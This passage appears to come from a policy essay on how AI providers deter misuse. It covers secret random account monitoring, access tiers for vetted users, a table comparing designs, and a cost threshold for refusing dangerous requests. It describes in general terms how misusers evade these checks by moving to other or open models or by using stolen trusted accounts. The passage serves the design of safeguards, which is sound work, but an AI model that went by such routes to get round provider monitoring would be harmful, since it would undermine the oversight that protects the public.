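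Secrecy also makes unfairness hard to detect. If a provider says it chooses accounts at random but actually watches people who write in Arabic or Russian, those people can't complain or correct mistakes in their records, because they don't know they are being watched. A provider could partly address this without revealing which accounts it is watching now. It could publish the share of accounts it monitors and the rules for choosing them, let an outside auditor check the list, and tell people they were monitored once an investigation has cleared them.

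Secret monitoring also can't prevent misusers from leaving. A thief in a city with Lojack would have to travel to another city to avoid it, while a misuser can switch to another company's model in a minute or run an open one with no monitoring. If several companies monitored secretly, misusers would have less reason to switch between them, but they could still use open models.

### Combining the designs

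A provider can combine designs by refusing the most dangerous requests from everyone, varying its treatment of dual-use requests by user tier, and investigating a secret random sample of all accounts. Anthropic already does the first two through its tiers, since some blocks remain in place for most vetted users.

| Design | Need for attribution | Exposure to leaks | Cost to honest users | Likely displacement |
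|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | None for refusals | Low, because no account has special access | High for security experts, low for most people | To other models, by misusers and refused experts alike |
| Targeted by vetting | High, because the provider has to know who is using each account | High | Low for vetted users, unchanged for those who can't qualify | To stolen or borrowed trusted accounts |
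| Targeted by suspicion | High, because the provider has to link behaviour to the right person | Moderate, because an old account with a clean record is worth stealing | Low for most people, high for those wrongly suspected | To new accounts |
| Combined | Needed only for dual-use requests and penalties | Moderate, because a stolen account still can't get the most dangerous help | Moderate, plus some loss of privacy | Mostly to other models |

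These entries follow from the arguments above and are not measurements. The last column is the least certain, because a provider can't easily see where people go. The provider could learn something by extending a tier to one region a few months before another and comparing the trade in stolen accounts in the two regions.

The earlier formula can help a provider decide which requests to refuse from everyone. When a harmful answer did $5,000 of damage, it made sense to help vetted users, because only 0.1% of their requests were harmful and the limit was about 1%. If a harmful answer did $100,000 of damage on average, as in the earlier example of a weapon, the limit would fall to 0.05%. The provider should then refuse vetted users too, unless it can vet them more thoroughly or the answer is worth much more than $50 to those who need it.
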